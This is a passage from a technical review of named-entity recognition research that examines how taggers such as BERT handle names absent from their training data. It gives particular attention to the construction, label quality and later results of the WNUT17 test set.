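In English, BERT scored only about 3 points lower on names with a conflicting label than on names with no label at all, but in Spanish it scored 33 points lower. Flair found more names than BERT in the English data overall, but its score there was 12 points lower on names with a conflicting label. The English results rest on 85 mentions and the Spanish on about 64, so neither set is precise. Because unseen types are rare, even a large weakness on them would hardly change an overall score.

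A third group, *type-confusable* mentions, consists of strings that have more than one class within the test set. They test whether a tagger can give the same string different labels in different sentences, which a memorisation baseline never does. They make up 6.3% of the English mentions, mostly because sports reports use city names for teams. BERT found and correctly classified 88.3% of them. A tagger that always chose one class per string would get many of them wrong, so BERT must use the sentence as well as the name.

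In the same tables, BERT found 87.9% of unseen mentions in the English data, which implies that it found about 96.4% of the seen ones. This gap of 8 or 9 points is little more than half the 15-point gap in recall for Stanford NER, an older tagger, on the original CoNLL03 test set. On OntoNotes, where 30% of the mentions were unseen, BERT's recall was about 94% on seen names and 80% on unseen ones.

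### Partly new names and the use of context

*Contextualized Embeddings in Named-Entity Recognition* (Taillé, Guigue and Gallinari, 2020) divides mentions into three groups to allow for names that are only partly new, such as "Rolf Ekeus" when the training data contain "Ekeus". An *exact match* appears in the training data with the same spelling and the same class. A *partial match* shares at least one word with a training name of the same class, not counting words such as "of". All other mentions are *new*. In the CoNLL03 test set, 52% of mentions are exact matches, 20% are partial matches and 28% are new, so more than two fifths of the mentions that are not exact matches still share a word with a training name of the same class.

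They then tested how much the sentence contributes to each group. ELMo first computes a vector for each word from its letters, and then adjusts the vector to the surrounding words. The team could leave out the second step. They could also leave out the bi-LSTM that reads the sentence during NER training, so that the tagger judged each word nearly in isolation. Only the final layer, which scores pairs of neighbouring tags, still connected the words. The F1 scores on CoNLL03 were:

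| Use of the sentence | Exact match | Partial match | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2 | 80.5 | 68.6 |
| Learned in pretraining only | 93.7 | 87.2 | 80.1 |
| Learned in NER training only | 95.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 |
| Both | 95.9 | 89.2 | 85.8 |

Using the surrounding sentence added less than 4 points on familiar names but 17 points on new ones. For a familiar name, the word alone was nearly always enough. The tagger still reached 68.6 on new names without using the sentence, so the form of a word contributes a good deal. Some of that score may again come from pretraining, since ELMo was trained on a billion words of news text that probably included many of these names.

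BERT's vectors also improved results mainly on new names. The team used the vectors as fixed input to a bi-LSTM tagger, without fine-tuning BERT, so the figures show what pretraining alone contributes.

| Training data | Test data | Vectors | Exact match | Partial match | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL03 | CoNLL03 | GloVe | 95.1 | 85.3 | 81.1 |
| CoNLL03 | CoNLL03 | BERT | 95.7 | 88.8 | 82.2 |
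| OntoNotes | OntoNotes | GloVe | 96.2 | 82.9 | 63.8 |
| OntoNotes | OntoNotes | BERT | 96.9 | 88.6 | 81.1 |
| CoNLL03 | OntoNotes | GloVe | 93.7 | 73.0 | 57.4 |
| CoNLL03 | OntoNotes | BERT | 95.1 | 82.9 | 73.5 |

BERT's advantage on exact matches was never more than 1.4 points. On new names it was 17 points within OntoNotes and 16 when the training and test data came from different collections, but only 1 within CoNLL03. CoNLL03 is therefore a poor dataset for measuring how much pretraining helps with new names. In OntoNotes, only 11% of test mentions are new with the classes used in this experiment, so the 17-point advantage adds less than 2 points to the overall score and is easy to miss there.

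Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Out-of-Entity Errors in Named Entity Recognition*, study *out-of-entity* mentions, which contain words that did not occur in training. Their definition is slightly inconsistent, referring to unseen words in some places and unseen names in others. They count each distinct name once, which gives a higher unseen share than counting every mention.

| Test set | Out-of-entity share of distinct names | F1 of a BERT tagger |
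|---|---|---|
| WNUT17 | 100% | 44.7 |
| CoNLL03, version with mostly unseen names | 96% | 64.5 |
| CoNLL03, version with typing errors | 86% | 81.2 |
| TwitterNER | 79% | 72.2 |
| JNLPBA | 67% | 71.7 |

The out-of-entity share alone does not predict the score, because the CoNLL03 version with typing errors has the third-highest share and the best result. For a fairer comparison, Jiang and colleagues also split TwitterNER into training and test data in six ways, with out-of-entity shares from 50% to 100% and roughly constant numbers of sentences and names. The F1 of all four taggers fell as the share rose, most steeply above 80%. Because the kind of text and the amount of training data stay nearly the same across the splits, this fall is better evidence that unseen names themselves are harder.

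Their own tagger, S+NER, adds a vector for the whole sentence to the vector of each possible name. Training moves the sentence vector closer to the vector of a correct statement such as "Milan is a location entity". These additions raised F1 from 51.8 to 58.3 on WNUT17, and by more, from 73.8 to 82.7, on JNLPBA, which has the lowest out-of-entity share. Extra information about the sentence evidently also helps with familiar names, or with finding where a name begins and ends.

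### New names for diseases and drugs

In medicine, a new string may be another name for a known thing or the name of something new. *How Do Your Biomedical Named Entity Recognition Models Generalize to Novel Entities?* (Kim and Kang, 2021) separates the two cases using the identifiers that databases give each disease and chemical. *Memorised* mentions have a string that occurred in training, *synonyms* are new strings for a concept that occurred in training, and *new concepts* are mentions where neither the string nor the concept did. String comparisons ignore capitalisation and punctuation.

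They fine-tuned BERT and BioBERT, a version of BERT with further pretraining on medical articles, on two collections. NCBI-disease contains disease names, and BC5CDR contains both diseases and chemicals. Between 62% and 65% of the test mentions were memorised ones. Recall was as follows:

| Data | Tagger | Memorised | Synonyms | New concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI-disease | BERT | 95.0% | 79.0% | 70.7% |
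| NCBI-disease | BioBERT | 95.5% | 80.9% | 84.1% |
| BC5CDR, diseases | BERT | 91.5% | 64.0% | 63.4% |
| BC5CDR, diseases | BioBERT | 93.3% | 74.9% | 73.7% |
| BC5CDR, chemicals | BERT | 97.0% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| BC5CDR, chemicals | BioBERT | 97.8% | 82.1% | 87.0% |

Both kinds of new name were harder than memorised ones, but neither was consistently harder than the other. Having seen a disease under another name apparently does not help much, which makes sense because the training labels do not mark "Motrin" and "ibuprofen" as the same drug. Medical pretraining raised recall by at most 2 points on memorised names and by up to 13 on new ones. Neither BERT nor BioBERT works purely as a lookup, since a simple list of the training names found 96.7% of the memorised disease mentions in BC5CDR, more than either model did.

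Kim and Kang then tested a name that did not exist before 2020. They collected 5,000 sentences containing "COVID-19" from medical abstracts and counted a mention as found if the tagger's span included the term. BioBERT dates from 2019, so its pretraining data did not contain the name either. BioBERT found 45.7% of the mentions after fine-tuning on NCBI-disease, but only 3.4% after fine-tuning on BC5CDR's diseases.

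The problem was the form of the name rather than the sentences, many of which mention patients or treatment. When Kim and Kang changed "COVID-19" to "COVID" and left everything else as it was, recall rose to 85.8% and 55.1%. The ending "-19" is unusual for a disease, and in BC5CDR the pattern of letters, hyphen and number belongs to chemicals such as "MK-486". NCBI-disease includes a disease called "EA-2", and when the researchers shortened this name to "EA" in the training data, recall on "COVID-19" fell from 45.7% to 11.2%. One training name thus had a large effect on a similar-looking name, which a count of exact matches would have missed. This is close to what Feldman's theory predicts for rare examples.

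They also looked at 100 errors on unseen disease names and attributed 36 to the labels that individual words had in training. For example, "encephalopathy" had always been the first word of a name there, so BioBERT marked only that word in "acute encephalopathy". To reduce this dependence, they changed the probabilities used in the training loss:

adjusted probabilities = softmax(log *p* + log *b*)

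Here *p* is the tagger's own prediction, and *b* gives the share of each tag among the word's occurrences in the training data. If a word nearly always has the same tag, *b* already predicts it, so the loss is small and the tagger learns little from that word. When labelling new text, the tagger uses *p* alone.

On BC5CDR's diseases, removing part of the influence of stored word labels raised BioBERT's recall from 74.9% to 77.1% on synonyms and from 73.7% to 74.7% on new concepts, and lowered it by about 1 point on memorised names. Results on the other data changed in the same directions. Stored word labels therefore cause some of the errors on new names, but this method only slightly narrowed the gap between new and memorised names. It also led to more false alarms, and overall F1 fell from 84.3 to 83.3.

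### Other differences between seen and unseen names

Except where researchers changed a name or its training label, these comparisons use names as they occur, so seen and unseen names differ in other ways besides whether they appeared in training. For example, a tagger that has stored no names might find 95% of short names and 75% of long ones. If 80% of the seen mentions but only 30% of the unseen ones were short, it would find 91% of the seen mentions and 81% of the unseen ones. The 10-point gap would look like memorisation but come entirely from length.

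Length is a realistic example, because each additional word makes the exact string less likely to have occurred before. *Separating Retention from Extraction in the Evaluation of End-to-end Relation Extraction* (2021) treats entity length as a factor in its own right, alongside overlap with the training data and the consistency of a name's labels. Unusual spelling is another factor, as "COVID-19" shows.

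The mix of classes can also make the gap look smaller. In the corrected CoNLL03 test set, Tu and Lignos found that 85.3% of person mentions were unseen, compared with 17.9% of location mentions. Persons therefore make up about half of the unseen mentions and 8% of the seen ones. They are also comparatively easy to recognise. In tests by Augenstein and colleagues, Stanford NER scored 90.5 on persons, 89.2 on locations and 81.5 on organisations. This raises the unseen group's score for a reason unrelated to memory, so the gap within a single class may be larger than the overall gap. Scoring each class separately would remove this problem, but not the others.

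Unseen names may also appear in less familiar sentences. Fu and colleagues trained a tagger for web text on each of six collections, using equal numbers of examples. Magazine articles covered the names in the web text less well than CoNLL03 did (an average coverage ratio of 0.15 against 0.37), but the tagger trained on them did better, with an F1 of 21.8 against 17.5. The phrases around names in the magazine articles were much more like those in the web text than CoNLL03's were. If new names tend to come with new topics, a low score on those names may reflect the unfamiliar wording. Putting different names into the same sentence avoids this problem.

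Finally, the names in a training set are mostly common ones, which also occur more often in pretraining text. A place missing from CoNLL03's 14,041 training sentences may still appear in the Wikipedia text used to pretrain BERT. Large language models are pretrained on far more text, so a name's absence from the fine-tuning data is even weaker evidence that it is new to the model.

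## The WNUT17 test set of rare and emerging entities

*Results of the WNUT2017 Shared Task on Novel and Emerging Entity Recognition* (Derczynski, Nichols and colleagues, 2017) describes a test set made for a competition, whose organisers tried to exclude every name that appears in the training data. Researchers who sort the names in an ordinary test set are limited to the unseen names it happens to contain, and in news text many of these are easy to recognise. The organisers were motivated by Augenstein and colleagues' finding that taggers do much worse on names absent from their training data. Researchers call the test set WNUT17, after the Workshop on Noisy User-generated Text.

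Tänzer and colleagues rely on WNUT17 for their claim that BERT largely fails to recognise rare entities. BERT scores poorly on it, but unseen names are only one of several reasons the test set is difficult.

### How the organisers built it

The organisers call an entity *emerging* if it is absent from data from *n* years ago, and *rare* if it occurs no more than *k* times in their data. They do not set a value for *n* or *k*. In practice, they used old tweets for training and collected newer texts from other sources for development and testing.

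| Part | Source | Date | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Twitter | 2010 | Tweets labelled for earlier competitions |
| Development | YouTube comments | Collected in April 2017 | Comments of 10 to 200 characters on the most popular videos |
| Test | Reddit comments | January to March 2017 | Sentences in which two programs both found a proper noun |
| Test | StackExchange posts and comments | January to May 2017 | 400 samples from each of five topics, such as films and physics |
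| Test | Twitter | 2016 and 2017 | Tweets from the time of major events, such as an avalanche at Rigopiano in Italy |

The number of tweets in the test set is unclear. The competition's web page, *Emerging and Rare entity recognition*, lists only StackExchange and Reddit as sources of the test file, but the notes released with the data, *Emerging Entities dataset*, mention tweets about four events.

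The organisers then listed every string marked as a name in the training tweets and discarded any development or test text that contained one of them. This also removed new names that appeared in the same text as a training name. StackExchange alone supplied 2,000 candidate texts, but the final test set has only 1,287 from all sources.

Derczynski and colleagues also write that avoiding all shared names was "too ambitious in the time available", which seems to contradict their description of the filter. Taillé and colleagues measured the overlap and found no exact matches. By their definitions, 12% of test mentions are partial matches, which share a word with a training name, and 88% are new. An exact match must have the same capitalisation and class, so a training name that reappears in lower case or with a different class would not count as one.

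The names are new compared with the training tweets, but many are not rare in English. Examples from the organisers' error analysis include "Donald Duck", "Crystal Palace" and "White House". Taillé and colleagues compared the test names with CoNLL03, whose news stories date from 1996. Counting only persons, locations and organisations, they found that 7% of all test mentions, and 26% of the locations, occurred in CoNLL03 with the same class. BERT's pretraining text was far larger than CoNLL03 and probably contained many more of the test names.

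WNUT17 has six classes: person, location, corporation, product, creative work and group. Sports teams, bands and non-commercial organisations count as groups. Fictional people and places count if they have names, so "Hogwarts" is a location. Three crowd workers labelled each text, and a program merged their labels, favouring keeping names over dropping them. The organisers then corrected the result by hand.

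### Counts that disagree

Two versions of the organisers' paper give different counts for the test set, and the total in the later version does not equal the sum of its class counts.

| Class | Development | Test, proceedings version | Test, revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 470 | 414 | 429 |
| Location | 74 | 139 | 150 |
| Corporation | 34 | 70 | 66 |
| Product | 114 | 127 | 127 |
| Creative work | 104 | 140 | 142 |
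| Group | 39 | 150 | 165 |
| Total as printed | 835 | 1,040 | 1,070 |
| Sum of the classes | 835 | 1,040 | 1,079 |

The printed 1,070 should probably be 1,079, since the other two columns add up correctly. *MINER* (Wang, Dou and colleagues, 2022) gives a third figure, 947 unseen entities, without explaining the difference.

The size of the training set is also uncertain. The paper gives 1,000 tweets with 65,124 tokens, or about 65 per tweet. Tweets were limited to 140 characters at the time, so nearly every token would have to be a single character. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "wnut_17"* lists 3,394 training texts, or about 19 tokens each, which is far more plausible. Another copy on Hugging Face has 2,395 texts, which is 999 fewer, so it may lack one batch of about a thousand tweets. Two studies that report training on WNUT17 may therefore have used different amounts of data.

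### Surface F1

The organisers used surface F1 as well as entity-level F1, because a test set meant to measure how well taggers handle varied names should not reward them for finding the same name repeatedly. To calculate surface F1, they collect one set of distinct pairs of surface form and class from the correct labels and another from the tagger's output, then compute precision and recall over the two sets.

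Suppose a test set contains six mentions of "London" and four other names that occur once each. A tagger finds "London" every time and nothing else.

| Measure | Correct items found | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-level | 6 of 10 mentions | 60% | 100% | 75.0 |
| Surface | 1 of 5 pairs | 20% | 100% | 33.3 |

Surface F1 also counts a repeated mistake only once. If a tagger wrongly marks "swift" as a person in ten sentences, that counts as ten errors in entity-level precision but only one in surface precision. Surface F1 doesn't measure consistency, because a tagger gets the same credit for finding "London" in one sentence out of six as for finding it in all six.

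### The systems of 2017

Seven teams took part, all before BERT existed.

| Team | Entity-level F1 | Surface F1 |
|---|---|---|
| UH-RiTUAL | 41.86 | 40.24 |
| SpinningBytes | 40.78 | 39.33 |
| SJTU-Adapt | 40.42 | 37.62 |
| Arcada | 39.98 | 37.77 |
| FLYTXT | 38.35 | 36.31 |
| MIC-CIS | 37.06 | 34.25 |
| Drexel-CCI | 26.30 | 25.26 |

Surface F1 was lower for every team, by 2 points on average. The organisers infer that the missed names were the less frequent ones. The gap is small because few names in WNUT17 recur often.

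With about 1,079 mentions, a recall near 40% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, even if every mention is independent. The winner's lead of one point could therefore be due to chance. Scores also changed while the organisers corrected their files. In the mailing-list thread *wnut17*, Derczynski (2017) reported that the scoring program had ignored the class when it computed surface F1, and a participant found malformed tags in the test data. The final entity-level scores were up to a point higher than those in Derczynski's first message.

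The systems handled common English first names such as "Becky" well but had more trouble when part of a name was an ordinary word. Some marked only "Andrew" in "Andrew Little". They also tagged "Smith" in "Smith Tower" and "Crystal" in "Crystal Palace" as persons. Some marked the ordinary word "swift" as a name, which the organisers attribute to the frequency of Taylor Swift in existing datasets. These last errors look like name memorisation, since a tagger has applied a word's usual label where it does not belong. Excluding every full training name from the test texts does not prevent them, because a tagger can still have memorised parts of names.

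Other errors have little to do with memory. Systems variously labelled Mahazgund, a village in Kashmir, as a corporation, a group, a person or not a name at all. "Amazon" is usually a corporation but is part of a product name in "Amazon Web Services". Creative works were especially hard because their titles can be ordinary words ("Rogue One") or run to six words ("Miss Peregrine's Home for Peculiar Children"). A tagger that had seen each title many times would still have difficulty mainly with titles that also occur as ordinary phrases.

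### BERT and ProtoBERT

Tänzer and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and their own model, ProtoBERT, on the WNUT17 training tweets. ProtoBERT assigns each token to the class with the nearest average vector.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 53.65 | 37.42 | 44.09 |
| ProtoBERT | 54.38 | 43.96 | 48.62 |
| ProtoBERT with running averages | 54.11 | 44.05 | 48.56 |

BERT scored only about 2 points higher than the winning system of 2017, and the best published result that Tänzer and colleagues knew of was 50.03. The same BERT model scored 89.35 on CoNLL03. Tänzer and colleagues write that the low score on WNUT17 "is attributable to the absence of entity overlap" between training and test data, which makes the examples of a class more varied.

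### Whether missing overlap explains the low score

WNUT17 alone cannot confirm this explanation, because it has no seen names to compare with the unseen ones. BERT found 37% of the mentions. Missing overlap would explain most of the problem if BERT found 95% of familiar names in the same kind of text, but not if it found only 45%.

There are many other possible explanations. CoNLL03 has 14,041 training sentences of edited news, and its test stories come from the same agency a few months later. WNUT17 has about a quarter as many training texts, all tweets, and its test texts are seven years newer and mostly from other websites. Different people labelled the training and test texts. A quarter of the test mentions are products or creative works, classes that CoNLL03 does not have. The development set also represents the test set poorly, since 56% of its mentions are persons and 5% are groups,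 compared with 40% and 15% in the test set. Tänzer and colleagues chose the version of each model that scored best on validation data, so this mismatch may have affected their choice.

Taillé and colleagues' experiments supply some of the missing comparison. They trained taggers on CoNLL03 and tested them on WNUT17, where a few names had occurred in the CoNLL03 training data. They also trained taggers on WNUT17's own tweets. All the taggers used BERT's vectors as fixed input. The WNUT17 scores cover persons, locations and organisations, while the CoNLL03 scores also include the miscellaneous class. The F1 scores were:

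| Training data | Test data | Exact match | Partial match | New | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL03 | CoNLL03 | 95.7 | 88.8 | 82.2 | 90.5 |
| CoNLL03 | WNUT17 | 57.4 | 56.3 | 32.4 | 37.6 |
| WNUT17 | WNUT17 | none | 77.0 | 53.9 | 57.0 |

The first column, which covers names that had occurred in training with the same class, is the most informative. On these names the news-trained tagger scored 95.7 in news and 57.4 in WNUT17, so something other than unseen names cost it 38 points. It did better on new names in news than on familiar names in WNUT17. A change of dataset alone does not cause such a drop, since the same tagger still scored 95.1 on familiar names in OntoNotes. However, the WNUT17 score is based on fewer than 60 mentions, and training on tweets would probably have raised it.

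The third row addresses that last problem. Training on the tweets, which share no full names with the test set, gave an overall score of 57.0, while training on CoNLL03 news, which does share some, gave 37.6. Similar text and labelling rules evidently mattered more than a small overlap in names.

The figures also permit a rough estimate of how much missing overlap matters. If the tagger kept its CoNLL03 scores on each group but faced WNUT17's mixture, its overall score would be about

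0.12 × 88.8 + 0.88 × 82.2 = 83.0

The change of mixture thus accounts for 7.5 of the 33.5 points between 90.5 and 57.0, or a little over a fifth. The other 26 points come from lower scores on names that were partly or wholly new in each test set. The estimate is rough because the CoNLL03 scores include one more class and F1 scores do not combine exactly in this way. However, the same calculation with CoNLL03's own mixture, in which 52% of mentions are exact matches, gives the measured 90.5.

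One objection is that new names in CoNLL03 may be unusually easy, since many appear in the regular layout of cricket reports. If the new names in WNUT17 are harder in themselves, some of the 26 points come from the names' form or obscurity, and not simply from their absence in training. Wang and colleagues' results give this objection some support. On the version of CoNLL03 with mostly unseen names, their tagger built on the larger BERT scored 64.4, far below the usual level for CoNLL03. Unseen names can therefore lower scores a lot in clean news text too, at least when researchers have inserted them.

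But MINER, Wang and colleagues' method, also gives a reason to doubt that memorised names are the main problem in WNUT17. During training, it replaces each name with another of the same class (e.g. "Berlin" with "Iceland"). One part of the loss rewards the model for keeping what the two versions have in common, and another penalises it for representing the two names differently. This training should help if the model's main weakness is relying on memorised names.

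| Tagger | CoNLL03 with unseen names | WNUT17 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 64.4 | 51.8 |
| BERT-large with MINER | 78.0 | 54.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 64.7 | 51.7 |
| RoBERTa-large with MINER | 79.2 | 54.9 |

MINER's gain was about 14 points on the altered news stories and 3 on WNUT17. The difference may partly be because the WNUT17 training set is smaller, so it offers fewer names to swap in, and because MINER's training method resembles the way the altered test set was made. MINER also only handles names of up to four words, so it cannot find longer film titles. Even so, MINER, which was designed to reduce name memorisation, did not correct most of the errors on WNUT17.

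Scores also vary with the class of name. *NERsocial* (2024), which introduces a dataset of social-media text about subjects such as food, hobbies and pets, reports low scores for every class in WNUT17 except persons. Test names in all six classes overlap equally little with the training names, so overlap cannot explain why persons are easier. Personal names do, however, have a more regular form, and there are more of them to learn from.

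Jiang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanism and Optimization Study on the Impact of Information Density*, put the blame on sparse context. Their example contrasts "Do you have tickets for Madison Square Garden?" with "Got tix 4 msg?", where almost nothing around "msg" identifies it as a place. They drew 23 subsets of the WNUT17 training data and trained two kinds of tagger on each. The F1 of both taggers correlated strongly (0.77 and 0.80) with what they call information density:

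density = (name tokens / all tokens) × (1 + 0.1 × log of the number of tokens in sentences with names)

Five other properties had much weaker correlations, including how often a name has several labels and how many pieces the tokeniser splits words into. However, the formula mainly measures the share of tokens that belong to names, not how informative the surrounding words are. If two subsets have about the same number of tokens, the one with the higher share also has more labelled names to learn from, which would itself raise F1. Jiang, Lai and colleagues also report resampling experiments that control for name rarity and label consistency, but neither control removes this problem.

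The lack of overlap between training and test entities probably lowers BERT's score on WNUT17, but the best available comparison suggests it is a minor cause of the low score. The test set would also be hard for a tagger that had memorised nothing.

### What ProtoBERT's higher recall means

ProtoBERT's F1 on WNUT17 was 4.5 points higher than BERT's. Nearly all of the improvement was in recall, which was 6.5 points higher, while precision was 0.7 points higher. ProtoBERT may have recognised more new names, or it may just have had a lower threshold for tagging a word as an entity.

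BERT certainly proposed too few names in WNUT17. Recall divided by precision gives the number of names a tagger proposes for each true one. For every 100 true names, BERT proposed 101 in CoNLL03 but only 70 in WNUT17, where ProtoBERT proposed 81. The way the organisers selected the texts may have made BERT propose too few. They describe the training tweets as unfiltered but chose many test texts because they were likely to contain names, so BERT probably learned to tag names less often than the test set required. Jiang, Lai and colleagues likewise argue that when most training tokens lie outside names, a tagger becomes biased towards the non-entity tag and loses recall.

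The figures also show how accurate ProtoBERT's additional proposals were. With 1,079 true mentions, the approximate counts are:

| | Proposed | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 753 | 404 | 349 |
| ProtoBERT | 872 | 474 | 398 |
| Difference | 119 | 70 | 49 |

About 59% of ProtoBERT's net additional proposals on WNUT17 were correct, compared with 54% of BERT's proposals. ProtoBERT therefore seems to have distinguished names from other words somewhat better. If it had only accepted candidates that BERT narrowly rejected, its additional proposals would probably have been correct less often than BERT's. They were on JNLPBA, where ProtoBERT also found more names but only 22% of its net additional proposals were correct.

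The evidence for this is weak, because the result depends on a very small difference in precision. The standard error of each precision figure is nearly 2 points. If ProtoBERT's precision were really 2 points below BERT's, only 43% of the additional proposals would be correct, and less caution would be enough to explain the result. The counts are also net figures, so they do not show which names each model found that the other missed.

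A fairer comparison would lower BERT's score for the non-entity tag by a constant until BERT proposed as many names as ProtoBERT. If ProtoBERT still found more true names, that would suggest it is better at recognising names. It would not show that ProtoBERT is better specifically at *new* names, because it might also be better at finding familiar names in this kind of text, and WNUT17 contains no familiar names to test this.

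### Later scores

Scores on WNUT17 have risen by about 20 points since the competition. The largest gains came from using bigger pretrained models and from looking up names.

| Year | System | Outside text consulted when tagging | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | UH-RiTUAL, competition winner | None | 41.9 |
| 2021 | ProtoBERT | None | 48.6 |
| 2021 | Earlier retrieval system cited by Hsu and Su | Google results | 60.5 |
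| 2022 | MINER with RoBERTa-large | None | 54.9 |
| 2023 | GlobalNER | Google, Wikipedia and related documents | 61.6 |

Taillé and colleagues show how much pretraining contributed. For persons, locations and organisations, a tagger using GloVe's fixed word vectors scored 32.9 on WNUT17, and one using BERT's vectors scored 57.0. On entirely new names the scores were 28.1 and 53.9. One reason is that GloVe has no vector for about 20% of the words in WNUT17's test names, compared with 5% in CoNLL03. A tagger using only ELMo's first step, which represents each word by its spelling alone, reached 49.1. With full ELMo vectors, a tagger trained on news scored 41.0 on WNUT17, higher than the 38.0 of a tagger trained on WNUT17's own tweets with GloVe and a small letter-based network.

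Developers have also pretrained models such as TweetBERT on social media text to expose them to informal spelling. This may help less on WNUT17 than the dataset's reputation as a Twitter dataset suggests, because much of the test set comes from Reddit and StackExchange, where posts can be longer and more conventional than tweets.

GlobalNER (Hsu and Su, 2023) works more like a person looking up an unfamiliar word. A first tagger marks possible names. The system then searches for each of them separately and for the whole sentence, ranks the results by how well they match the possible names, and gives the best ones to a second tagger along with the original text. In one example, searching for a whole sentence about "black widow" at "london fashion week" returned a passage about the clothing company Nasty Gal, while searching for the two names separately returned the Wikipedia page on Black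 Widow and the fashion week's official site.

This is a sensible way to build a tagger, but it changes what the test measures. A system that finds a web page describing "Rogue One" as a film does not have to work out the class from the comment alone. The search also took place years after the comments were written, and a name that was emerging in early 2017 may have had a long Wikipedia article by 2023. The score therefore does not show how well the system would handle a name that had only just emerged.

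In the latest improvement, Jiang, Lai and colleagues use a language model to find passages with little information around a name and rewrite them by translating them into another language and back. They report gains of 1.0 to 4.5 points across several taggers and datasets, including a new best result on WNUT17.

Large language models can also tag names in classes for which they have had no labelled examples. *The Million-Label NER* (2026) tests four versions of GLiNER, a family of small models that compare possible names with written class labels. Without training on either dataset, they scored 70.0 to 72.1 on the Broad Tweet Corpus and 61.6 to 66.5 on CoNLL03, so tweets are not always harder to tag than news. The comparison is uneven, because CoNLL03 has a class called "miscellaneous", and a model can hardly guess from that word alone which names belong in it.

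WNUT17's classes pose a similar problem. A model can't tell from the class names alone that the organisers wanted "product" to cover tangible goods with their official names, or that a football club is a group and not a corporation. *GoLLIE* (2023) fine-tuned a large model to follow the written guidelines given to human annotators, which improved results on tasks without labelled examples. Zhan and colleagues found that large models often assign the wrong class, which they attribute to a mismatch between what the models know and a dataset's detailed rules. A prompted model could therefore recognise "Amazon Web Services" and still be marked wrong for the class it assigns.

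WNUT17 is still used to test large language models. The EvalScope toolkit, for example, offers it as a task with five labelled examples in the prompt. The texts and labels have been public since 2017, so a recent model's pretraining data may include them.

### Label quality and human performance

A score of 61.6 would be more impressive if people agreed with the labels only 75% of the time, but Derczynski and colleagues give neither a human score nor a figure for agreement among their annotators. They do say that even experts find some names hard, such as "kktny" in the tweet "so.. kktny in 30 mins?!", and that short texts often lack the context needed to choose a class.

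The procedure makes agreement between annotators difficult to estimate afterwards. According to the notes released with the data, four academics made the final corrections in four separate parts. This suggests that each part had one corrector, in which case no text was corrected by two people whose judgements could be compared. The organisers also let annotators decide how to label Twitter account names, which may stand for a person, a company or a city.

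The corrections made in July 2017 show some of the errors. One tag marked a comma as the continuation of a group's name, and another marked the word "Advertise" as the continuation of a creative work's name, but no earlier tag had marked the start of either name. The two published counts of mentions in the test set differ by 39, or nearly 4%, though this does not show how many of the remaining labels are wrong. The organisers invited users to submit further corrections, so copies downloaded at different times may differ.

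Errors in test labels lower every system's score, even that of a tagger that recognises new names perfectly. They also make small differences between systems harder to interpret, especially when a classifier trained on the 2010 tweets has learned labelling habits that the later annotators did not share.

### MultiCoNER

MultiCoNER is a later series of competitions with similar aims. It covers more languages, and its second edition uses much finer classes. *SemEval-2023 Task 2* (2023) reports that many teams again used outside text, including search results, Wikipedia paragraphs and lists of alternative names. One team identified the likely Wikipedia entry for each name before choosing its class. Another found that adding text improved its tagger even when the text was unrelated to the sentence. A higher score with retrieved text therefore doesn't prove that the system used any information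 about the name.

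## Changing only the names, the context or the year

A low score on WNUT17 can have several causes. To isolate one, researchers can take sentences that a tagger already labels correctly and change one part of each. If only the name changes, the sentence's topic and layout cannot explain a different result. Comparing results on seen and unseen test names does not rule out these explanations, because the two groups of names occur in different sentences.

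The table applies these changes to "U.N. official Ekeus heads for Baghdad". It shows how two imaginary taggers would label the last name, one that only looks up stored names and one that uses only the surrounding words.

| Change | Input | Stored names only | Surrounding words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | U.N. official Ekeus heads for Baghdad | Right | Right |
| Swap the name | U.N. official Ekeus heads for Thungapuram | Wrong | Right |
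| Hide the name | U.N. official Ekeus heads for ___ | Wrong | Right |
| Hide the sentence | Baghdad | Right | Wrong |
| Change the context | U.N. official Ekeus talks about Baghdad | Right | Perhaps wrong |

Swapping one name for another can change several properties at once. "Thungapuram", an Indian place name, is absent from the CoNLL03 training data, has an unusual spelling for English news, and is probably rarer than "Baghdad" in pretraining text. A wrong tag after the swap shows that the tagger depended on the name, but not which of these properties mattered. Changing the year is a less controlled test because the sentences change too. Researchers can keep only the news agency, the kind of article and the labelling rules the same.

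### Hiding the name or the sentence

Agarwal, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretability Analysis for Named Entity Recognition to Understand System Predictions*, compared taggers given only a word with taggers given only its context. Their context-only bi-LSTM used the network's states just before it reached the word from each side, which excluded the word itself. They fine-tuned BERT in the usual way and, during testing, replaced one word at a time with a meaningless token. They also fine-tuned a BERT model on single words alone.

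The table gives F1 counted by token rather than by mention. The Wikipedia column shows scores for taggers trained on CoNLL03, while MUC-6 is a news collection with its own training data.

| Tagger | CoNLL03 | Wikipedia | MUC-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of training words | 67.7 | 39.8 | 65.2 |
| bi-LSTM, word and context | 91.0 | 63.6 | 90.9 |
| bi-LSTM, context only | 59.8 | 30.2 | 61.1 |
| BERT, word and context | 92.5 | 75.2 | 96.7 |
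| BERT, word only | 80.3 | 58.0 | 76.5 |
| BERT, context only | 51.6 | 52.2 | 73.5 |

On all three test sets, taggers scored higher with the word alone than with the context alone, and the team concludes that taggers learn mostly the words. BERT's margin was 29 points on CoNLL03 but only 3 on MUC-6. The team attributes the large margin to the overlap between CoNLL03's training and test names, but the overlap is about 64% of name tokens in both datasets. A more likely reason is that contexts in MUC-6 are more informative, since 35% of its person names follow a title such as "Mr.", compared with under 3% in CoNLL03.

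The F1 scores also understate how well BERT used context. On the Wikipedia text, BERT found names about as often when the words were hidden (76.2% recall) as when they were visible (75.1%). But its precision fell from 75.4% to 39.7%, because it marked many hidden ordinary words as names. Hiding a word also hides its capital letter, which is often the best sign that it is a name. BERT had also never seen the meaningless token during fine-tuning, and may have treated it like an unfamiliar name. On CoNLL03, however, hiding the words reduced recall from 93.1% to 64.1%.

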